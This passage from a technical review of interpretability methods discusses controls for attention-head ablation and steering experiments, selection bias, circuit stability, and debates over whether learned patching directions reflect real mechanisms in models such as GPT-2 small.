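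Matching control heads by layer is important because many selection methods favour certain layers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) tested heads with sharply concentrated attention, which are more common in late layers. As a control, the experimenters removed the same number of other heads from each layer. This was no longer possible when they removed 512 heads, about 27% of the model's heads. In a layer where 60% of the heads were being tested, only 40% were left to serve as controls. The experimenters instead used the 60% with the least concentrated attention, so a third of the controls were also tested heads. This kind of overlap makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

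Random directions come in several kinds, and *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three. A direction drawn from the whole space matches the tested one only in length. It may point somewhere the model's activations rarely go, and later layers may hardly respond to it. A stricter control draws from the space of the eight directions along which activations vary most. The third control rebuilds the direction from the same matched pairs of examples, but flips the sign of each pair's difference $d_i$ at random before averaging:

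$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

This keeps the examples and the method but breaks the link with the label. But the new direction can still resemble the original. For example, if every $d_i$ were the same vector $d$, the average would always be a multiple of $d$, and rescaling it to the original length would give $d$ or $-d$.

Raj used three controls for steering the residual stream: shuffled labels, a random direction of the same length as the real one, and a direction that changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by as much as the real one did. The last is the most demanding, since two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Across 109 settings, the real directions produced an average gain of 0.124 on held-out questions, while all three controls stayed near zero.

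Reversing the sign makes it possible to split an effect into two parts. If $E_+$ and $E_-$ are the effects of equal pushes in opposite directions, each compared with no steering, then

$$\text{directional part} = \frac{E_+ - E_-}{2}, \qquad \text{common part} = \frac{E_+ + E_-}{2}$$

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from social events in stories. At one steering strength, the reported figures imply that steering towards social events raised their frequency by 17.1 percentage points and steering away lowered it by 24.4. The part of the effect that depends on direction is half the difference between these changes, or 20.7 points, and the part common to both directions is their average, −3.6 points.

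The random direction in that experiment lowered the frequency by 6.6 points. With this direction as the baseline, the two effects become 23.7 and 17.8 points, so the upward push now looks stronger. The directional part is the same with either baseline.

Shuffling directions among the heads, as Sahin and colleagues did in the false-belief experiment, adds little to the random-direction control. Only an unrelated task can show whether the heads matter specifically to the task being studied, because heads may pass every comparison with random heads and still matter to almost everything the model does.

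### Why the same prompts overstate the effect

A head's measured effect is its true average effect plus an error that depends on which prompts the experimenter happened to use. Heads with a large positive error are more likely to rank near the top, so the top heads' measured effects are too high on average.

If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any true effect on a task, and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the five highest-ranked heads would still have an average measured effect of about 0.11 nats, which would fall to about zero when the same heads were measured on new prompts.

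Estimates chosen for being large tend to exceed the true effect, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on choosing between treatments in experiments, describes this bias and lists methods that partly correct it, such as shrinking extreme estimates. Testing the chosen heads on fresh prompts is simpler.

Fresh prompts help only if the experimenter fixes the list of heads before using them. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies rankings of language models, points out that the bias appears even when every model takes a held-out test only once, because sorting by score favors lucky errors as well as ability. An experimenter who re-ranks the heads on the held-out prompts and reports the new top five reintroduces this bias. The same applies to choosing a layer, token position or steering strength.

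*ObserverBench* (2026) separates head selection from testing. The experimenters ranked 784 heads by attention and ablated each of the top 32 on one set of prompts. They then ranked those heads by the lower end of each effect's estimated range, which penalises heads with noisy results, and kept eight, with at most two per layer. They tested these eight on 256 separate prompts.

Each of the eight selected heads had a control head from the same layer that shared its keys and values and had similar attention and output length. The experimenters did not match the heads on causal effect, since this would have removed the difference they were looking for. Ablating the selected heads lowered the margin much more than ablating the controls.

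### A complete design: copying in GPT-2 small

Huang, whose paper also identified the misplaced ablation hook, combined these checks in one small experiment. It used 200 examples of the word-copying task described earlier. Before measuring any head, Huang split the examples evenly into one set for choosing heads and another for testing them.

On the first half, Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. The five heads with the largest effects were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average.

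For the first control, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model. For the second, Huang drew 1,000 sets that matched the chosen five by layer (three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11) but excluded the chosen heads. Neither control needed extra runs of the model, because Huang had already measured every head.

| Heads | Average held-out effect (nats) | Middle 90% of the random sets |
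|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 | |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 control sets matched the chosen five. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the chosen one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{R + 1}$$

which gives 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for each control. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so the winner's curse was probably small here. The scores are averages over heads removed one at a time, so they do not measure what the five do together.

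It is much less clear whether these heads are specific to copying. Huang measured their effect on simple additions and subtracted it from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, which implies that removing the heads worsened performance on the additions by 0.273 nats, about two thirds of the effect on copying. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference fell to 0.056 nats, and p rose to 0.274.

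The identity of the heads also suggests that their role is general. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where a change can affect all later layers. Zeroing a head also removes its constant output as well as its response to the prompt. None of the five is among the four induction heads of the IOI circuit, although induction heads are known for copying repeated sequences.

Addition is a weak comparison because GPT-2 small can't do it even with every head intact. A task of similar format that the model can do would be a better test, but Huang tried no other tasks. In DistilGPT2, the same procedure gave a held-out effect of 0.586 nats and a difference between tasks of 0.492, which no random set matched.

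Huang orders causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, an effect specific to the task, and a known mechanism. The GPT-2 result reaches the third level, an intervention effect. Without the addition task, one could easily have described these five heads as copying heads.

### Visual heads under two tests

Several studies have reported heads in vision-language models that look at the relevant part of an image. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) examined how such results depend on the method of choosing heads and on the test. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention each paid to a target region, and varied three parts of the method:

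- The question asked about a position ("the N-th panel from the left") or an object ("Find the truck").
- They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the model's answer.
- The images were comic panels or photographs.

This gives 12 combinations, and for each they took the top 100 heads, about 9% of the model's heads. Lists from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. The median overlap was 84 heads when the images changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when they measured attention in a different place. The lists were therefore stable under new data but depended heavily on the method.

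The steering test was the one described earlier, with four photographs in a grid and a multiple-choice question. The experimenters added $\beta = 10{,}000$ to the chosen heads' attention scores for one photograph and subtracted it for the other three. With $c$ as the correct answer, the score is

$$S = P(c \mid \text{steered to correct}) - P(c \mid \text{steered to wrong})$$

The masking test used one photograph and stopped the chosen heads from attending to it. The score is how much this lowers the probability of the correct answer, minus how much it lowers that probability when the photograph shows something unrelated to any of the options.

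The table gives the results for the six sets of heads chosen with photographs. The p-values come from the same formula as Huang's, using random heads from the same layers. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

| Question about | Attention measured from | Steering, chosen heads | Steering, random average | Steering p | Masking, chosen heads | Masking p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
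| Position | Last token | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.38 | −0.002 | 0.86 |
| Position | Answer | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Position | Question | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.24 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Object | Last token | −0.132 | 0.257 | 0.81 | −0.002 | 0.76 |
| Object | Answer | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| Object | Question | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.004 |

None of the 12 sets of heads steered the answer significantly better than random heads from the same layers, and the lowest p-value was 0.14. The model depended most on the set in the last row, but that set's steering score was almost identical to the average for random heads.

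Under masking, all four sets chosen by attention from the question beat all 20 of their random sets, and none of the four chosen by attention from the last token did. But with 12 tests, some could succeed by chance, and 20 random sets are too few to correct for this. The smallest p-value they can give is 0.048, which rises to 0.57 when multiplied by 12. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for each of the two sets with object questions and attention from the question. Both beat all 250, by 17 and 19 standard deviations, with a corrected p-value of 0.048.

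They also checked whether masking these heads simply damages the model. Other groups of heads, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400, scored at most 0.025. The 100 heads with the highest attention to images scored −0.002, so high attention to the image is not enough to make a head necessary.

A further test suggests why attention from the last token was a poor guide. Masking the last set in the table only at the question and answer options had the full effect (0.140), while masking it only at the last token had none. The model seems to extract the image information it uses while processing the question, before it reaches the last token.

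Steering may have given a null result only because of the extreme strength used, which came from earlier work. Adding 10,000 to some attention scores makes a head put almost all its attention on those positions, so it stops attending to the text and the other photographs. Doing this to any 100 heads is a large disruption. In a small pilot with $\beta = 3$, the two sets that passed the stricter masking test had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, compared with random averages of −0.103 and 0.204. Both scored higher than all five random sets, but with only five, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6.

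### Why one random draw is not enough

The random sets in the steering test had scores from −0.34 to +0.84, even though each had the same number of heads per layer as the set it was compared with. Whether a chosen set that scores 0.15 looks effective therefore depends on which random set it is compared with. Neither the layers of the random heads nor how much they attended to images explained the spread.

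Using one random set also limits the p-value, which under the formula can't fall below 1/2, however large the gap. Both studies whose methods Kadir and Sonntag compared used a single random set: *Gaze Heads* by Gandikota and Bau, and the work of Park and colleagues on visual retrieval heads.

Kadir and Sonntag also relied on single random draws in some of their experiments. On eight other benchmarks, each of the four sets chosen by attention from the question steered better than its random set, in one case scoring 0.288 against −0.117. Three of the four random sets had negative scores, which widened the gaps. The first test shows that a single draw could easily produce such a result.

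The number of random draws needed depends on how much they vary. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* used five random directions, and its main standardised effect was between 4.84 and 5.06 with each. This effect is averaged over 12 combinations of model and labels, which evens out some of the variation. Measuring the spread requires several draws, so it makes sense to report the range of the random results along with their average.

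### A null result: steering towards correct reasoning

The ChainSearch experiments also used random heads as a control. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to solve puzzles by combining six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each step and can backtrack, and it solved 71% of the puzzles. By the end of an attempt, a linear probe could rank successful attempts above failed ones about 94% of the time.

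They then looked for a direction that would make the model solve more puzzles. They built directions from probe weights, from differences of means, and by training a vector to make correct answers more likely. They chose the settings on validation puzzles and tested them on different puzzles, comparing each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same puzzle.

In the main comparison of attention heads, steering corrected at most 5 of 256 answers in any setting. Steering along the difference of means corrected 5 and spoiled 4, while the trained vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering all the available heads along the probe weights corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering the heads whose outputs best separated the two classes had no consistent advantage over steering random heads, however many heads the experimenters steered.

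This is good evidence against a large benefit, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. If steering had no overall effect, nine changed answers would split 5 to 4 or 4 to 5 about half the time, and even a 7 to 2 split would not be statistically significant. The experimenters also compared steering strengths on only 16 validation puzzles per setting, so they may have missed a better strength. Since no heads gave a reliable improvement, the comparison with random heads can't show whether the ranking would find useful heads in a model where steering works.

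The controls prevented a false positive. The study tested 236 settings on held-out puzzles, and in a search that large some settings will help by chance. The best of them, reported alone, would have looked like a modest success.

### How stable circuits are

With a fixed method, the rankings of heads were stable in both Huang's experiment and Kadir and Sonntag's. Circuits, which specify the connections between components, are less stable. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

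$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of equal size share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their connections, so a Jaccard index of 0.5 means that they share two thirds.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that varies with the sample of prompts. They used fast gradient-based methods to find circuits for IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To imitate drawing new samples, they bootstrapped each dataset, resampling it 100 times with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The bootstrap figure may be lower partly because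 each resampled dataset repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of them.

They trace the instability to variation between prompts. When they measured each connection's effect in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average. With the gradient approximation, it was often larger than the average. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the error in the exact measurements to about 5%, so their variation alone is not a serious problem. The cut-off adds to the instability because a small error can move a borderline connection into or out of the circuit.

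Changing the settings of the method had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the Jaccard index between a circuit and the most typical one fell as low as 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on the greater-than task. But the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, and their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Because they reproduce the model so badly, their disagreement is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

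Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also recommend reporting how much the circuit's error varies and testing other settings and corruptions.

Two circuits that share few connections may still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data. In each model, they searched for a circuit three times in each band and three times in a mixed sample, for a total of 75 circuits. Pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index between 0.385 and 0.795, depending on the model, and pairs from different bands averaged between 0.366 and 0.763.

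The gap between the bands was small but statistically reliable. Further tests suggested that it did not come from the models processing rare and common words differently. Only 1% to 2% of the connections that seemed specific to one band appeared in all three searches. Adding such connections to the shared core helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band they came from. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. They also advise testing each circuit on the other conditions before concluding that two circuits are different mechanisms.

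Researchers can also disagree because they make different but reasonable choices. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven such choices, including the ablation, the measure of the effect and the corrupted prompts. Every option came from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the threshold, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

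Mahale asked whether a company could use a circuit to document its model under the EU's AI Act, and used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour is and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. When all analyses used the same measure of the effect, two analyses still disagreed 59.4% of the time.

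Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size by location alone, they disagreed 27.1% of the time. Across all sizes, random circuits disagreed less than real ones, at 67.7%, because any large random circuit touches every component and so produces the same statement. But at a fixed size, the full statements disagreed 27.5% of the time for real circuits and 42.3% for random ones.

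Mahale argues that these circuits, unlike those of Makou and colleagues, are not interchangeable. Two circuits agreed 60% of the time on which prompts they got right, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracy. The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed, while Mahale varied it. A third of Mahale's circuits had just 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. At that size they were right only about half the time, so they had little real performance to compare.

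Under Mahale's proposed standard, researchers would list and run every reasonable version of the analysis, then report the share that supports the most common statement. They would also report how many analyses produced no circuit and break the results down by circuit size. A statement would be acceptable for filing if its share reached a threshold set in advance. The most lenient threshold Mahale considered was 80%, about twice the IOI statement's share. The result depends on which analyses count as reasonable, so a company could raise its share by listing fewer of them.

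## Interventions that produce more than the network does

An intervention's effect can be larger than that of every random control and replicate on new prompts, yet still come from a pathway the model doesn't use on ordinary text. These tests show that the chosen head or direction makes a difference when the experimenter intervenes, but the model may produce the answer another way without the intervention.

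### States that no prompt produces

Zero ablation and strong steering carry the most obvious risk, because both can push a head's output far outside its usual range. Later layers' responses to such outputs are weak evidence of how those layers normally work.

Using values from real runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a component's outputs are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius 1. An experimenter takes the first number from the output (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). Both outputs are on the edge of the disc, but the combination (1, 1) is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. Patching a head similarly mixes values in the residual stream, combining the head's output on one prompt with everything else from another.

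Grant and colleagues then tested three methods in language models: adding a difference of means, rebuilding a state with a sparse autoencoder, and patching along learned directions. All three moved states measurably away from the natural distribution. The methods can still be valid, because the displacement may lie along directions that don't affect later layers. But it can also activate a part of the network that is normally inactive, as it did in a small network they constructed.

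The network has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. It answers A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural states. The edit adds the average A state minus the average B state, with no multiplier.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
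| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes both B answers to A, but for the first B state it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state.

The side effects may appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, which depends on unit 3 and on a signal from the context. Without the edit, the model answers C only if that signal exceeds 1.25, but after the edit to the first B state, 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested the edit only with weaker signals would miss this change.

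As a partial remedy, they trained directions with an added penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the displacement without lowering the patches' success rate. They caution that a smaller displacement makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

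Patching along a direction replaces only one part of a component's output. If $h$ is the output in the current run, $h^*$ is the output on the other prompt, and $v$ is a direction of length one, the patched output is

$$h + \left[(h^* - h) \cdot v\right] v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a $v$ for which this patch gives the answer the experimenter wants. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can create a signal instead of finding an existing one.

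Suppose a component outputs two numbers, (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (−1, 0) on the corrupted one, and later layers ignore the first number and add the second to the logit difference. The first number is "disconnected" because it varies with the prompt but has no effect. The second would have an effect if it changed, but it never varies, so it is "dormant".

Patching the whole clean output into the corrupted run changes nothing that later layers use, but patching only along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ does. The two outputs differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along $v$ is (1, 1). Adding it to the corrupted output, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The dormant number changes from 0 to 1 because the disconnected number differs between the runs, and this raises the logit difference by 1.

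Makelov and colleagues found a close match in GPT-2 small. They trained directions to encode the order of the first two names in IOI sentences, using pairs of sentences that differed only in that order. One direction was in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but had seemed to contribute little to the task. The other was in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the results on sentences with new names and templates. A fall of more than 100% means that the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one, on average.

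| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, part the name movers' queries ignore removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

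Intervening on the MLP direction cuts the logit difference almost in half, although replacing the whole activation slightly increases it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminates most of this effect, whereas the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in the equivalent test. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The direction therefore seems to depend on where the layer sits in the network, not on anything it learned.

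This can easily happen in an MLP. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space don't affect its output. An attention head maps 64 numbers to 768, so its output projection need not discard anything, though later layers may still respond weakly to some of what the head writes.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their deepest objection is that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. In the example with two numbers, we could describe the output just as exactly by its parts along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both parts vary with the prompt, and both affect the logit difference, one by +1 and the other by −1. In these coordinates, the component carries two signals that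 cancel, neither of which is disconnected or dormant, and patching along $v$ changes one of them.

Wu and colleagues also argue that testing an explanation by removing the disconnected part can reject a correct one. They use a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input $x$ to three hidden units as $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal. Patching its value from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 gives an output of 5, but patching along only its connected part gives 1.8.

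That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But then the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP writes 768 numbers instead of one.

Wu and colleagues consider a direction that changes 4.2% of answers in GPT-2 a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component matters if intervening on it removes half of the logit difference, even if this rarely changes the answer. Another result in Wu and colleagues' reply supports this argument. They trained directions for name order on single heads in layer 8, and none changed any answers, not even in the S-inhibition head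 8.6. Intervening on heads 8.6 and 8.10 together changed less than 20% of answers. A low rate of changed answers therefore can't rule out that a component contributes.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. They prefer the one with a dormant pathway because they predict such directions in every MLP between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Wu and colleagues would read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

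Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation, but the causal question has a clearer answer. Replacing the MLP's entire output with its output for the other name order would still leave the model preferring the correct name. Patching the whole activation shows what the layer passes on when the names are swapped, not everything it could make the model do along a learned direction.

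### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general rule. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between a component's outputs on the two prompts, and let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference, which measures how strongly the logit difference responds to each number in the output. To first order, meaning that we ignore curvature, patching the whole output has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. Patching along a direction $d$ of length one has the effect

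$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If we split the output into perpendicular directions, the effects of those directions add up to $w \cdot \Delta$. The effect of one direction can therefore exceed the total only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number.

For example, suppose the logit difference is the sum of two numbers, so $w = (1, 1)$, and changing the prompt raises only the first number, by 1, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$. Let $d$ be the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, (0.924, 0.383).

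| Patched | Change in the two numbers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Part along $d$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Remaining part | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The part of the change along $d$ has a 21% larger effect than the whole change. It raises the second number by 0.354, although changing the prompt doesn't affect that number at all, so it isn't a purer version of the signal. The remaining part lowers the second number by the same amount. This negative effect appears only because we divided the change this way, not because the network has an opposing mechanism.

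The halfway direction always has the largest effect for a single pair of prompts. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, and is less than 90°, then

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The ratio is 1.207 at 45° and grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°. At exactly 90°, as in the dormant-pathway example, the whole has no effect but the halfway direction still does. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle in the final residual stream for tasks with two possible answers and found a median of 79.7°, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3.

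### What happens when only the objective changes

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable. Training therefore keeps favouring a larger effect even after the direction's effect matches that of the whole state, and the learned direction moves towards the halfway direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether interventions produce more than the network does in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They patched the final residual stream at the last token, where copying the whole state must give exactly the total effect of changing the prompt. The effect of the direction learned with cross-entropy exceeded this total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect across models.

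A second round of training started from the same directions but minimized the squared distance from the total effect instead of cross-entropy. The results were a median of 3.0% away from the total. The networks, prompts and patching method were unchanged, so most of the excess must have come from the objective. The excess also appeared on held-out prompts from one dataset of facts, where the directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could.

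At earlier layers, one token's state usually carries only part of the total effect, so the reference for the learned direction is the measured effect of patching that whole state. The direction's effect significantly exceeded this reference at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in six small models. Training the direction to match the total effect left a similar excess, because the total was too high a target for most single locations. Training it to match each location's reference instead brought the results close to that reference.

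Much of the excess at these layers comes from changes in attention. In one set of movie-review prompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to complete a verdict on the film. Patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while patching along the learned direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their unpatched values, the effect of patching along the learned direction fell to 9%. That patch had therefore worked mainly by making later heads attend more to the verb.

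Outside the IOI task, patching along two directions built without reference to the effect produced slightly less than the whole-state effect, summed over all locations. The difference of means produced 0.88 times that effect, and the average gradient produced 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them was also untrained, but it produced 2.11 times. The excess therefore depends on the direction used, and training for a large effect is an efficient way to find a direction that produces it.

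In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues reported that patching one learned sentiment direction at every token position of a layer in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% on a logit-difference measure. Patching the layer's entire state at every position reproduces the other prompt's run, so it scores exactly 100%. To first order, patching everything except the direction must therefore score −9.8%. The 109.8% doesn't mean that the direction captures sentiment better than the full state that contains it.

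The result also isn't strong evidence that the direction really exceeds the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%. The code also trained the direction only at the adjective, so the objective never directly rewarded its effect at all positions. The evidence that objectives inflate effects comes from the experiments that changed only the objective.

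An excess also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. They have other evidence that it is faithful, including that the S-inhibition heads write to it.

### Checking a steering result against the head's own output

Steering adds another way to exceed the network, because the experimenter also chooses the size of the shift. Patching along a direction can never move the output further than the natural difference $\Delta$, but $\alpha$ has no such limit. A steering result therefore needs two comparisons, made on the same prompts:

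1. Patch the head's whole output from the matched prompt, and compare the effect of steering with the effect of this patch.
2. Measure how far the head's output differs between the two prompts, and compare the steering shift with that distance.

Either comparison can miss a problem that the other would catch. In the dormant-pathway example, the edit has a length of 1.41 and the natural difference has a length of 2, so the edit's size looks normal. Only the effect of the whole output, which is zero, reveals the problem. A steering effect may also happen to match the effect of the whole output but require a shift fifty times the natural size.

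The reference for name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small on corrupted IOI prompts is its PIE, 2.575. If steering this head raised the logit difference by 6 on the same prompts, the head's own output would account for less than half of the increase. The reference would be much smaller on clean prompts.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, made both comparisons for function vectors, the sums of average head outputs that can trigger a task. They edited the residual stream at the last token rather than the individual heads. They tested a Qwen model on putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model on translating English words into Spanish. For each task, the examples in the prompt had shuffled answers, while those in a matched prompt had the correct ones.

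To measure the reference effect, the experimenters copied the last token's state from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer, which reproduces the correct prompt's answer by construction. The table gives the other effects as a share of the reference effect, for 64 new prompts per model.

| Edit at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's state | 1.4% | −1.5% |
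| Add the function vector at its natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Size of the working vector, relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |

At the strength used for steering, the vector clearly controls the answer. But it has almost no effect at its natural size, and copying only the state that the model naturally reaches at that layer also has almost no effect. Steering therefore didn't work by restoring that state. This may be because the last token doesn't yet carry much information about the task at these layers, and later heads still attend to the shuffled examples. The vector may also include the outputs of heads from later layers, which the natural state at the chosen layer can't contain.

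In Llama, other directions of the same length as the function vector had effects between −32% and 8.5%, so the function vector's direction mattered. In Qwen, three other directions built from prompts or tasks reached 61% to 67%, more than the function vector, while a random direction reached 17.5%. The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there, so it doesn't show how common this pattern is.

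They also found an edit that later computation does use as expected. They trained a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the internal representation of a written state without changing the visible text. If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to the new state. It did so on 80% of test items under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

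A function vector for the same task also produced the target state on 64% of held-out items under the first set of rules. However, the vector's update was 2.19 times as large as the matching edit, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the dimensions that the successful edit used. The two interventions gave similar answers but changed the model's state in mostly different ways.

Patching a head's whole output gives a reference value for what the head passes on, but the head's importance can exceed that value. A head in an AND circuit may have no effect until another head changes too. Tanyel and Ayvaz allow for this by also patching each location together with one other location in its layer, and keeping whichever setting has the larger effect on separate prompts. The equivalent for a head is to patch it together with a likely partner and subtract the partner's own effect. Patching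 whole states can also restore more than the total effect. In Pythia-410m, copying the whole states of just the adjective and the verb at one layer restored 121.7% of it, because the patched run mixed states from two different prompts.

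## Why locating a component does not guarantee that steering it works

Researchers often locate the part of a model behind a behaviour because they want to change that behaviour. Experiments since 2023 have found cases where the part a test picks out is not a good place to intervene, and where a successful intervention does not confirm the test's result.

### Editing facts away from where they are stored

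An early warning came from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), who studied 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, such as the country where a university is located. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject's name, restored the clean MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. They then used the editing method ROME to change one MLP layer's weights so that the model would give a chosen false answer, such as "Sweden" instead of "Spain".

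In GPT-J, a layer's tracing effect was a poor predictor of how well edits to that layer worked. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

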